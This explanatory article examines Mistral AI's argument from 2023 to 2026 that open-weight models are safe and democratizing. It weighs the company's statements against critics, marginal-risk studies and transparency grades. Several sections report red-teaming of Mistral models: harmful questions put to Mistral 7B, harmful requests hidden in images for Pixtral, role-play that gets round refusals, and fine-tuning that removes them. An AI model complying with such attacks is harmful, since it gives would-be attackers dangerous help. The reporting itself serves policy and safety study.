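# Mistral AI's case that open-weight models are safe and democratizing

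## What open weights are, and Mistral's first case for them in 2023

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, which write text and code and answer questions. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Mensch became its chief executive. Since its first release that September, Mistral has argued that developers should publish their models for anyone to download. It says this makes AI safer, because outsiders can check the models, and more democratic, because a few large firms no longer decide what everyone else may use. Critics reply that nobody can take back a published model, even one that turns out to be dangerous. Mistral was still making its case in October 2026, when it released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, for download.

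An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. The weights are the numbers, billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model and alter it. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through an API (application programming interface), which passes their requests to the maker's servers and returns the answers.

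Open-source AI, in the strict sense, means releasing more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which defines the term for ordinary software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the model, along with the training code and enough detail about the training data for others to build something equivalent. Mistral often says "open source" when it means open weights.

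An API customer can send requests to a model and read its answers, but the maker can log or filter those requests, cut the customer off, or replace the model with a new version at any time. Someone who holds the weights can run the model offline, keep the same version indefinitely and measure what happens inside it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can also change how the model responds to harmful requests, so a hospital can make its copy more cautious and someone else can train the refusals out. Guardrails are the training, filters and instructions that make a model refuse such requests, and any filters that run on the maker's servers are not included in the download.

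### The statement of 27 September 2023

Mistral AI first argued publicly for open weights in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), which it published alongside its first model, Mistral 7B. The piece opens with the history of web browsers and operating systems, where proprietary products came first and open ones such as WebKit and Linux followed. Mistral expected open AI models to overtake closed ones "for most use cases" in the same way, and quickly.

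Mistral then made a political argument, calling community development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias" in a technology that will shape culture. A later passage of the statement explains how. When a business builds on a closed API, the provider controls what the model will and will not write, so if one provider serves millions of people, its editorial choices apply to all of them. With open weights, there can be many versions of a model with many different slants. This is a stronger reason to expect variety than to expect less bias, since every version inherits whatever the original training data put into the model, and Mistral chose that data.

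Mistral also presented itself as "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly". It developed this argument about market power much further once it also had closed models to defend.

Mistral's more concrete claim is that developers who hold the weights can set their own guardrails and "the editorial tone they desire" instead of accepting a provider's choices. This is true of open weights without any evidence about how communities behave, and it is equally true for people who want no guardrails.

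Mistral made its safety argument in one short paragraph, calling open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI". It argued that public institutions and private companies could audit open models for flaws, and that the models would help detect bad uses of AI, above all misinformation, which it expected to increase "unavoidably".

The detection claim is hard to assess, because a tool that spots machine-written falsehoods need not have open weights itself. *Mistral 7B*, the technical paper on the model by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, soon offered some related evidence. It described using the model to sort prompts into acceptable ones and several harmful kinds, including illegal activity, hateful content and unqualified medical or legal advice. Of the prompts the model classed as acceptable, 99.4% really were acceptable, and it correctly identified 95.6% of all the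 acceptable prompts. Mistral used its own test set, and misinformation was not one of the categories. The practical benefit of open weights here is that a forum or newspaper could run such a moderator cheaply on its own machines, without sending users' posts to another company.

The statement is also a sales document. In much of it, Mistral tells businesses that open models cut costs, protect private data and adapt to specialised work. Mistral closes by committing to release "the strongest open models" alongside a commercial range, which it said it would also supply as "white-box" products, with weights and code. Mistral stood to gain from persuading people, but that isn't evidence that it was wrong.

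### How Mistral released its first model

Mistral released the model by posting a bare magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link is a string of letters and numbers that identifies a file on BitTorrent, a network where each person who downloads a file can pass it on to others. No central server holds the file, and as long as one person keeps sharing it, nobody can delete or change it, including Mistral.

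The release post, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), described a model with 7.3 billion weights that beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model nearly twice its size, on every benchmark Mistral ran. Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Mistral also released a chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, which it had fine-tuned on public datasets as a demonstration. The post now includes a warning that this version "does not have any moderation mechanism".

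The technology news site 404 Media concluded from archived copies of Mistral's site that Mistral added the warning about moderation only after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, had posted results from testing the model. Röttger had asked it harmful questions and circulated a list of 178 questions and answers. 404 Media also ran its own tests. According to its article *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model would explain how to kill one's wife, list the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing and say what one needs to make crack cocaine. Its refusals were inconsistent. It described how to attack a woman in the street, but when someone asked how to beat his wife, it refused and suggested a therapist. The article gives examples but no failure rate, so it doesn't show how often the model complied.

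Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all, and had either run no safety tests or kept the results to itself. Röttger told the site that if Mistral wanted to publish an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start.

Mistral gave a fuller answer in its technical paper that October. Jiang and colleagues wrote a four-sentence system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, telling the model to be respectful and avoid harmful content. With it, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts they tried. The system prompt modestly lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, from 6.84 to 6.58. The system prompt Meta had written for Llama 2 lowered the same model's score to 6.38. They also asked both companies' models how to "kill a Linux process", a routine computer command. Mistral's model explained how, while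 Llama 2 declined, treating the question as violent.

The Linux example is a fair point in favour of letting users set their own guardrails. The 175 refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the system prompt. The prompt does protect a business from its own customers, who cannot remove it.

### Does outside scrutiny make the models safer?

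For outside scrutiny to make a model safer, outsiders must first get the weights and find a flaw, ideally one they could not have found through an API. They must then report it to someone able to act, who must agree that it is a flaw and repair the model. Finally, the repaired version must replace the faulty one in the hands of the people who would do harm with it.

Mensch has cited the record of open-source software to support this argument. In May 2024, TIME asked him whether he could imagine keeping a model closed because of what it could do. He answered "not in the foreseeable future" and said that "the safest technologies today are the open source technologies", citing operating systems and cybersecurity.

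The comparison holds up well for an honest business. A bank that runs an open-weight model can test it on its own cases, fine-tune it to fix a fault without waiting for the maker, and keep using a version it has checked. Open weights also help auditors repeat each other's tests, because two laboratories that download the same file can be sure they are testing the same model. That is hard to guarantee with a closed model that its maker updates without notice.

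The comparison with source code fails in other respects. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and see what a correction will do. Nobody can read weights that way, so testers mostly look for flaws by trying inputs and reading the outputs. The training code and data are a closer counterpart to source code, because one could use them to see why a model behaves as it does, but Mistral does not publish them.

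The larger difference is that the people who need to install the fix may not want it. When a security hole turns up in a web server, the people running it are the likely victims, so they install the patch. When a model turns out to give detailed help with a poisoning, the people who pose the danger would rather keep the old version. The maker of a closed model can change it for all users at once, but with an open-weight model, Mistral can only publish a better file and ask people to switch.

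In Mistral's case the chain also broke earlier, because the company didn't agree that there was a flaw. It regarded what Röttger had reported as a design decision. Mistral AI's *Model weights*, a documentation page listing releases up to July 2025, describes the company's open models as "not tuned for safety" so that users can "test and refine moderation based on their use cases". Two later releases, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, both from spring 2026, do refuse nearly all harmful requests that a user states plainly, though giving the model a character to play still gets round the refusals.

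In May 2025 the American company Enkrypt AI published the most detailed outside test of Mistral's models. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) examined Pixtral 12B and the larger Pixtral Large, which both take images as well as text. The testers wrote 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They turned each prompt into an image paired with text, so that the image could contain the harmful request while the text looked innocuous. Human reviewers helped judge the models' text answers. On average, 68% of the prompts drew harmful content. In one case, both models suggested ways to make the nerve agent VX persist longer in the environment.

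Headlines reported that Pixtral Large was 60 times more likely to produce child exploitation content than OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pixtral Large cannot have failed on more than 100% of prompts, so a ratio of 60 means the other models failed on at most 1.7%. If they were given the same 500 prompts, they failed on eight or fewer, and judging a few responses differently would change the ratio a lot. The 68% figure is more reliable and still shows a serious problem.

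Enkrypt AI had a commercial interest in the findings of its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025). The report recommends safety training, guardrails and continuous monitoring, and the website that hosts it offers products for detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks. In its press release, Enkrypt acknowledged that such risks can occur in any multimodal model. The commercial motive is one reason to want someone else to repeat the test. Another is that Enkrypt withheld most of the prompts because of their content.

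Mistral did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson told Euronews Next that the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety", would examine the results in detail, and was "partnering with Thorn" on this kind of testing. Mistral had made child-safety commitments in 2024 with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. But *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (Davies, 2025) reported that Thorn said it was not then working with Mistral on any such testing, though the two were in discussions.

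Neither investigation's method required access to the weights. Enkrypt reached Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform, and it ran its comparison on two closed models. In 2023, Mistral had no hosted service yet, so somebody had to download Mistral 7B before anyone could question it, but the testing itself consisted of typing questions and reading answers. If Mistral had offered both generations of model only through an API, Röttger and Enkrypt could have found the same faults, and Mistral could have corrected them for every user.

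Open weights help this sort of testing modestly, because other companies can host the model and its maker cannot block critics from using it. An entry in AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, records an automated test of Mistral Small on the servers of Together AI, a separate company. The software made 25 attempts to provoke toxic language, and the model passed 24.

Some research requires the weights because it examines the inside of a model, or alters the model and observes the result. For instance, researchers can trace which internal activity precedes a refusal, or measure how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. Mistral 7B suits such work because it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and academic groups have used it. This research is the best support for the scrutiny argument, but it is not what Mistral promised in 2023. It adds to general knowledge of how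 language models work, which may make later models safer, but that is different from an auditor finding a fault in a Mistral model and Mistral fixing it.

### What Mistral does not disclose

Even with all of a model's weights, a person needs information about its training data to answer some questions about it. These include whose books and personal data the model was trained on, and whether the training data contained benchmark questions, which would inflate the model's scores.

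Mistral has disclosed little about its models. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that grades models on openness, assessed the company's December 2025 flagship in *Mistral Large 3* (2026). It lists the weights as available under Apache 2.0 but has "no information provided" for pretraining and fine-tuning data, and it found no training code or scientific paper. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025, zero on all 20 of its questions about data. The assessors quoted Mistral's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." They also found no published evaluation of the model's risks, an omission Röttger had also criticized with Mistral 7B.

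In the TIME interview, Mensch said Mistral would "really love to enable" transparency about training data but had to weigh it against trade secrets. He said much of Mistral's intellectual property lay in how it selected and treated data, and that for a small company this was "the only thing we have".

This argument has some merit, but it doesn't justify everything Mistral withholds. A recipe for filtering and mixing data can be a real advantage over competitors, but the case for keeping a list of sources secret is weaker. Open Future, a European policy group, contends in its opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that all the large developers train on much the same public material, so naming it would give away no meaningful secret. The European Union's AI Act settled part of the question. As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of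 Training Content for GPAI models*, it obliges makers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, partly so that people can enforce their copyright and data-protection rights.

The duty took effect for new models in August 2025. When Mistral released Mistral Large 3 that December, it described the model's training data in one paragraph, which listed public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and its own users' conversations. Open Future printed this paragraph beside the equivalent passages from OpenAI and Google, and the three are about equally vague.

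Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and Mistral has since disclosed more about its training data. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Ministral 3 3B, a small open-weight model. The document is dated 31 July 2025, four months before the model's release, but the researchers who graded it give the date as 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. Mistral reported more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text and named two of its own models as sources of synthetic data. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. It entered "NA" in the field for the names of its web crawlers, and described types of website in the field for the most relevant domains.

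The graders work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. In AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) they gave the summary 58% for transparency and 59% for usefulness, a C on both, and noted the missing list of domains. All five Mistral summaries in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of such grades, have the same pair of Cs, and the Lab could find no summary for two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small. A selection from the table shows how little open weights have to do with openness about data:

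| Model | Maker | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | open | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | open | B+ | B+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | open | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | open | D+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | closed | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | closed | C | D+ |

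Mistral's summaries are a little more useful than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but far less useful than those of developers who aim to publish everything.

The gap already matters in one dispute. In February 2026 the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged an accusation that Mistral had trained Mistral Large 3 on thousands of copyrighted books, songs and articles without permission. The OECD's *Mistral AI Accused of Massive Copyright Infringement in Model Training* (2026), an AI-generated digest that does not represent the organisation's views, reports that investigators got the model to reproduce substantial portions of protected works and accused Mistral of disregarding owners' opt-out requests. Mistral AI stated in its summary for Ministral 3 3B that its crawlers respect robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should not access.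 The weights of Mistral Large 3 are free to download, but an outsider would need Mistral's records to find out which pages its crawlers collected.

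## The dispute over misuse, 2023 to 2025

A week after Mistral 7B came out, Mensch told a conference that its readiness to answer harmful questions "was not a mistake", as Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported. He thought the best way to make a model safe was to build one that could answer anything and then instruct it what not to answer. He held application makers responsible for the second step, but thought companies like Mistral should supply the tools. Over the next eight months he developed this into a general argument that publishing weights carries no risk.

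### Mensch's argument

In December 2023 Mensch told Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that technology is neutral and that a language model is "not really different from a programming language". In the extracts published in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), he complains that people confuse the model with the applications built on it, and sees no point in regulating "a mathematical tool".

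In early 2024, Arthur Mensch called existential risk "ill defined" and said that evidence was lacking that language models help people make bioweapons, according to *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, a transcript published by the investor Elad Gil. He wanted the debate to focus on bias and on controlling models' output. He said that generating text is "never an enabler of very harmful behavior" and that the limit on misinformation is the difficulty of spreading it, since writing it was never hard. He made an exception for imitated voices and deepfakes, which he found "very concerning" and said Mistral had avoided.

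That May he told TIME: "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." Nobody had banned the C programming language because people can write malware in it, he said, and Mistral's models were no different. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model is a neutral tool, like a programming language, and does no harm until someone applies it.
2. Governments should regulate the uses of neutral tools and leave the tools alone.
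3. Text does not enable very harmful acts.
4. Developers can predict what their models will be able to do.
5. Open publication is the best way to keep software safe.

Therefore, publishing the weights of a text model brings benefits and no risk, and the law should regulate applications.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about text. A program that clones voices is as neutral as one that writes emails, and it does no harm until someone uses it. If neutrality were enough to make a model safe to publish, Mensch would have had no reason to avoid voice cloning. He avoided it because of what people could do with it, and his critics wanted to judge text models the same way.

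In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Mensch used the distinction between model and application to oppose rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). Mistral had opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer under its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister. According to Social Europe, O played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose such rules. France, Germany and Italy proposed exempting foundation models altogether. The final Act did regulate them, with partial exemptions for open ones. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that by March 2025 Mensch was calling the Act premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state".

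### The critics' reply

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, answered the three governments that same month in *Protect the EU AI Act*, which names Mistral as a company the exemption was presumably meant to protect. It likens the neutral-tool argument to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Restrictions on making and distributing guns can still reduce deaths, even though a gun does nothing until someone fires it. The Institute added that few other products can give people instructions for writing malware or spreading a pathogen.

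The gun comparison shows that neutrality alone doesn't exempt a tool from regulation, but it doesn't show that language models are more like guns than like C. That depends on how much they help someone who means harm, and C helps very little. A compiler translates a finished program into machine code, so the programmer must already know how the attack works. A capable model can write the program, explain why it failed and suggest a fix. Mensch described models as a "more abstract" kind of programming language, but a more abstract language also requires its user to know less.

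Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made the fullest case against publishing the most capable models. They feared that future models would reduce the expertise needed to make biological and chemical weapons or to attack critical infrastructure. Publication would also spare attackers the main expense, which is training. They estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. An attacker looking for a single critical flaw may not need many answers.

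A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the monitoring that an API allows, including inspection of the data people use for fine-tuning. Thousands of versions without guardrails already circulate, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Seger and colleagues point out that there is no "undo" function if a serious danger comes to light after release.

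The permanence of a release matters only if the thing released might prove dangerous. The programming language C cannot be recalled either, and nobody monitors what people compile with it. Seger and colleagues worried that models might prove dangerous because developers have often discovered what a model can do only after releasing it, and other people can later make it more capable by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. Mensch answered that Mistral's models have "predictable capabilities", but Mistral published no tests of dangerous capabilities with Mistral 7B to support this. A developer that wrongly keeps a harmless model closed can also correct the mistake by publishing it a year later, but it cannot withdraw a dangerous model once it has published it.

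Seger and colleagues conceded that open-source development had brought large net benefits so far, that the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, and that their view of how publication would shift the balance between attackers and defenders was tentative. They wanted developers to assess risks before release and to keep some future models closed "at least initially". Mensch could foresee no model that Mistral would hold back, so they disagreed with him about what a developer should commit to in advance, not about whether Mistral 7B was catastrophic.

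### Marginal risk

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could do already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They propose assessing it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
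2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose, for illustration, that criminals attempt a type of email fraud 10,000 times a year and succeed 2% of the time. Then a company publishes a model that writes more convincing emails, so more people try the fraud and they succeed more often. Banks eventually improve their filters and bring the success rate back down.

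| | Before the release | After it, with old filters | After it, with new filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Successful frauds | 200 | 300 | 240 |

The marginal risk is 100 frauds a year until the banks respond and 40 a year afterwards. Someone who counted every fraud in which criminals used the model might report 240, six times the later figure. The marginal risk also depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it had sold access through an API, and criminals had got round its controls often enough to commit 225 frauds, publishing the weights would add only 15.

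Rare disasters are much harder to assess. Suppose, for illustration, that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That would add ten expected deaths a year, but nobody could detect the change by counting attacks. Mensch said that evidence on bioweapons was lacking, but the evidence would look much the same whether or not the risk had doubled. For the same reason, his critics couldn't show that it had.

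Kapoor and colleagues examined two real cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers have long had tools for this, defenders can run the same tools on their own systems first, and there was no known case of attackers succeeding with an open model. They noted that this judgment assumes defenders will keep their better access and that more capable models won't shift the advantage to attackers.

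They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and someone with no expertise can then use it on a laptop or phone. Such images had already harmed victims, and good defences looked hard to build. The finding supports Mensch's worry about deepfakes and counts against neutrality as a general defence of open release.

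They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right. But Mensch had some grounds for complaining about the evidence, even though missing evidence falls well short of showing "no risk".

### Later evidence on open weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published a study of marginal risk for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers learn too little by checking whether a model refuses harmful requests as released, because attackers can alter it. They therefore tested the most dangerous version they could make. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but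 without the means to train such a model from scratch.

On four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and lower on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and no model could break through the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little risk beyond existing open models, and OpenAI released it.

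OpenAI was judging its own product, and its team called the results noisy. The team did not alter the rival open models in the same way, but this probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The study is decent evidence that a developer in 2025 could publish a much stronger model than Mistral 7B without adding much danger. It is also an example of the testing that would support a claim that a model's capabilities are predictable.

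Wallace and colleagues did not conclude that open release is safe in general. They expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. They also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one added much. In the fraud example, if ten successive models each raised the number of successful frauds by 5% over the one before, that number would climb from 200 to about 326, though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

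How long such reassurance lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones at less than a year in a November 2025 update (Bengio, Molchanovskyi and colleagues, 2025). The update also noted that three leading developers had recently added safeguards to new models because of internal test results. If the gap stays that short, open models will soon have similar abilities, and their users will be able to remove the safeguards.

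*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the next full edition, appeared in February 2026. According to the policy institute IISD, it found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. The AAP press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs. It doesn't specify whether those tools run on open models, so this is better evidence against the comparison with C than against open weights. Bengio went further in Fortune (2026) that April, warning that open models could ultimately be more dangerous than powerful closed systems such as Anthropic's Mythos.

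### Which premises depended on weak models

Mensch had a good case on bioweapons in 2023 and 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Enkrypt's later discovery that Pixtral would discuss nerve agents doesn't overturn this, because Enkrypt counted harmful answers without measuring how much they would help. But Mensch's case depended on what models could do at the time. In 2023 Anthropic described the effect as "likely small today" and expected it to become serious within two or three years. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High risk in biology and chemistry.

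The broader claim that text never enables very harmful behaviour was already too strong. Program code is text, and Mensch concedes in his comparison with C that people use the language for malware. Seger and colleagues also cited evidence that models could write convincing, targeted fraudulent emails at negligible cost. A narrower claim, that the models of the time seldom supplied what a serious attacker lacked, would have been easier to defend, but it too depended on the models being weak. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, went from solving 5% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark to 96% in about two years.

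The point about misinformation is stronger, because someone who can produce a million false articles still needs readers. But even in 2023, an experimental system called CounterCloud could find political articles, write replies, and promote them through tweets and invented journalists. Seger and colleagues cite it as a demonstration but give no evidence that it persuaded anyone. It suggests that models can do some of the work of distribution, though social media companies still control much of a post's reach.

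The distinction between model and application works well for a hospital or a bank, however capable the model is. TubeGraph, a site that summarises podcasts automatically, attributes to Mensch the idea that regulating applications would put "second order pressure" on model makers, because businesses would demand models they could control. This is plausible for businesses, but a criminal who downloads the weights answers to no regulator and wants no guardrails, so he puts no such pressure on the model's maker. This gap mattered less in 2023, because a criminal had to supply most of the skill. Mensch expected models to improve quickly. When Gil asked how soon they would outperform people at most office work, he said things would look "very different" in three years, especially if developers could make agents reliable.

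## Closed flagships, independence from US firms and the return to open weights, 2024 to September 2026

Mistral withheld the weights of its best models while Mensch was telling interviewers that publishing weights carried no risk. It opened its first paid API on 11 December 2023. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) offered developers two models whose weights were already public and a stronger prototype, Mistral Medium, whose weights were not. For almost two years afterwards, nobody could freely download Mistral's most capable general model and use it commercially.

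| Model | Released | Can anyone download the weights? | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | December 2023 | no | proprietary | through Mistral's API |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | no | proprietary | API, Microsoft's cloud, or a private contract |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | yes | Mistral Research License | API, or own machines with a separate commercial licence |
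| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | no | proprietary | paid access |
| Magistral Medium | June 2025 | no | proprietary | paid access |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | yes | Apache 2.0 | free |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | yes | modified MIT | allowed, with added conditions |

Mistral Large 2's licence covered only research and non-commercial use. Willison pointed out in *Mistral Large 2* that this made it less open than Llama 3.1, which Meta had released a day earlier. A company that wanted to run the model on its own machines for business needed a second licence from Mistral. Mistral retired the model on 30 March 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0*. A university with a copy can still run it for research, but a business that had relied on the API had to move to another model because it had no licence to run its own copy.

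### The "white-box" promise

In 2023, Mistral AI promised "white-box" commercial models, with weights and source code, to customers who would run them on their own servers or in a private section of a cloud. The promise did not extend to the public.

Mistral kept a good part of this promise. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) offered "access to our model weights" for Mistral Large to customers with "the most sensitive use cases", but it did not mention source code. Everyone else used the model through an API, the arrangement Mistral had called "closed and opaque" five months earlier. The private copies also did not support the argument about outside scrutiny, since a bank with a contract could audit the model for its own purposes but an independent researcher could not obtain it.

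Mensch denied that Mistral had changed course. He told TIME in May 2024 that it had always intended to offer leading open models alongside paid "premium features". Developers would start with the free models and pay when they wanted something faster, stronger or easier to maintain. Some customers would run Mistral's software themselves, in which case "we disappear from the loop". The 2023 statement supports him, since it also announced a commercial range, and Mistral could commit to the strongest open models while keeping a stronger closed one.

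He also said the paid products were necessary because Mistral needed "a valid business model". But in May 2026 he told French deputies that Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development that year and aiming for €1 billion in revenue, so investors must still have been paying for much of the work. Mistral doesn't seem to have needed a closed flagship to grow, since by 2026 it was publishing its flagships and charging for hosting, software and engineers who work inside customers' businesses.

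### The 2024 Microsoft deal and "open-washing"

Mistral launched its first closed flagship on the day it announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would sell Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service, supply computing power and invest €15 million. The investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round.

Mistral had lobbied over the AI Act as a European challenger to the American tech giants. Three members of the European Parliament brought this up after its deal with Microsoft, according to RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*. Kim van Sparrentak said the story about European champions seemed to have been "a front for American-influenced big tech lobby". Alexandra Geese wanted an investigation. Brando Benifei, who had overseen the Act's drafting, said the deal showed that Parliament had been right not to weaken the safety rules for the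 most powerful models.

Microsoft's €15 million investment was about 3% of the €490 million Mistral had raised in 2023, which does not support the idea that Mistral was a front. Mensch described the deal as a reseller agreement with a "small convertible note", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024). He asked for patience over further open models because Mistral had only about 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips. *Microsoft partnership with France's Mistral AI won't face British antitrust probe* (Gemmell, 2024) reported that the European Commission looked into the partnership and that Britain's competition watchdog decided not to investigate it.

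The lawmakers had stronger grounds to complain about Mistral's candour. The French think tank IRIS, in *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, judged that Mistral had probably already been considering a proprietary model while it campaigned for looser rules on open ones. If so, lawmakers were weighing an exemption for open models without knowing that the company asking for it was about to keep its best model closed. But the concessions mainly concerned open source, so Mistral's closed flagship gained little from them.

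Yann Lechelle, a former head of the French cloud company Scaleway, told Sifted that selling any major software service depends on the dominant cloud companies and strengthens them. Mistral had set out to weaken an oligopoly, but Microsoft, one of its members, also made money from each sale of Mistral Large through Azure.

Critics have two grounds for accusing Mistral of open-washing, which means presenting a product as more open than it is. One is that Mistral uses the term "open source" while withholding its training data. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that open-source purists object to this. Mensch replied, "It's as open as you can be." That is wrong, because the makers of Apertus and SmolLM3 publish their weights and disclose far more about their data.

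The other charge is that Mistral advertised the openness of its smaller models while restricting its best. In March 2025 it put up a billboard in Silicon Valley saying that most of its models were "actually" open, a dig at Meta, whose licences restrict use more than Apache 2.0 does. But Mistral's best general model at the time was a version of Large 2, which businesses could use less freely than Meta's models. The word "most" was accurate, and Mistral had published many useful models under a licence with almost no restrictions, so the charge applies more to its slogans than to its releases.

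### What DeepSeek changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best comparable model, and its MIT licence allowed anyone to use it commercially. Until then, Mistral's free models had competed mainly with Meta's, and its paid models with American APIs. Customers could now use a model close to the frontier without paying for a licence, which made it hard to sell commercial licences for models like Large 2, whose free licence covered only research.

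Within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "been on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, in an answer quoted by Willison (2025). He did not name DeepSeek in that answer. In March Mensch spoke to Goldman about a renewed focus on open source to compete with DeepSeek, and in August OpenAI published gpt-oss.

Mistral did not extend its renewed focus on open weights to its best models for another nine months. Medium 3 and Magistral Medium, its answer to R1, were both closed. According to Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, Magistral trailed a DeepSeek model. In December, Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, calling it "our most capable model to date" in *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025). DeepSeek had weakened the commercial case for closed weights, but Mistral took most of the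 year to act on that.

### Who controls a model that others depend on

On 12 May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. The record, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), has him warning that France will become a "vassal state" unless Europe builds up its own AI industry, for which he gave it about two years. His argument there, together with what he told companies that July, runs roughly as follows:

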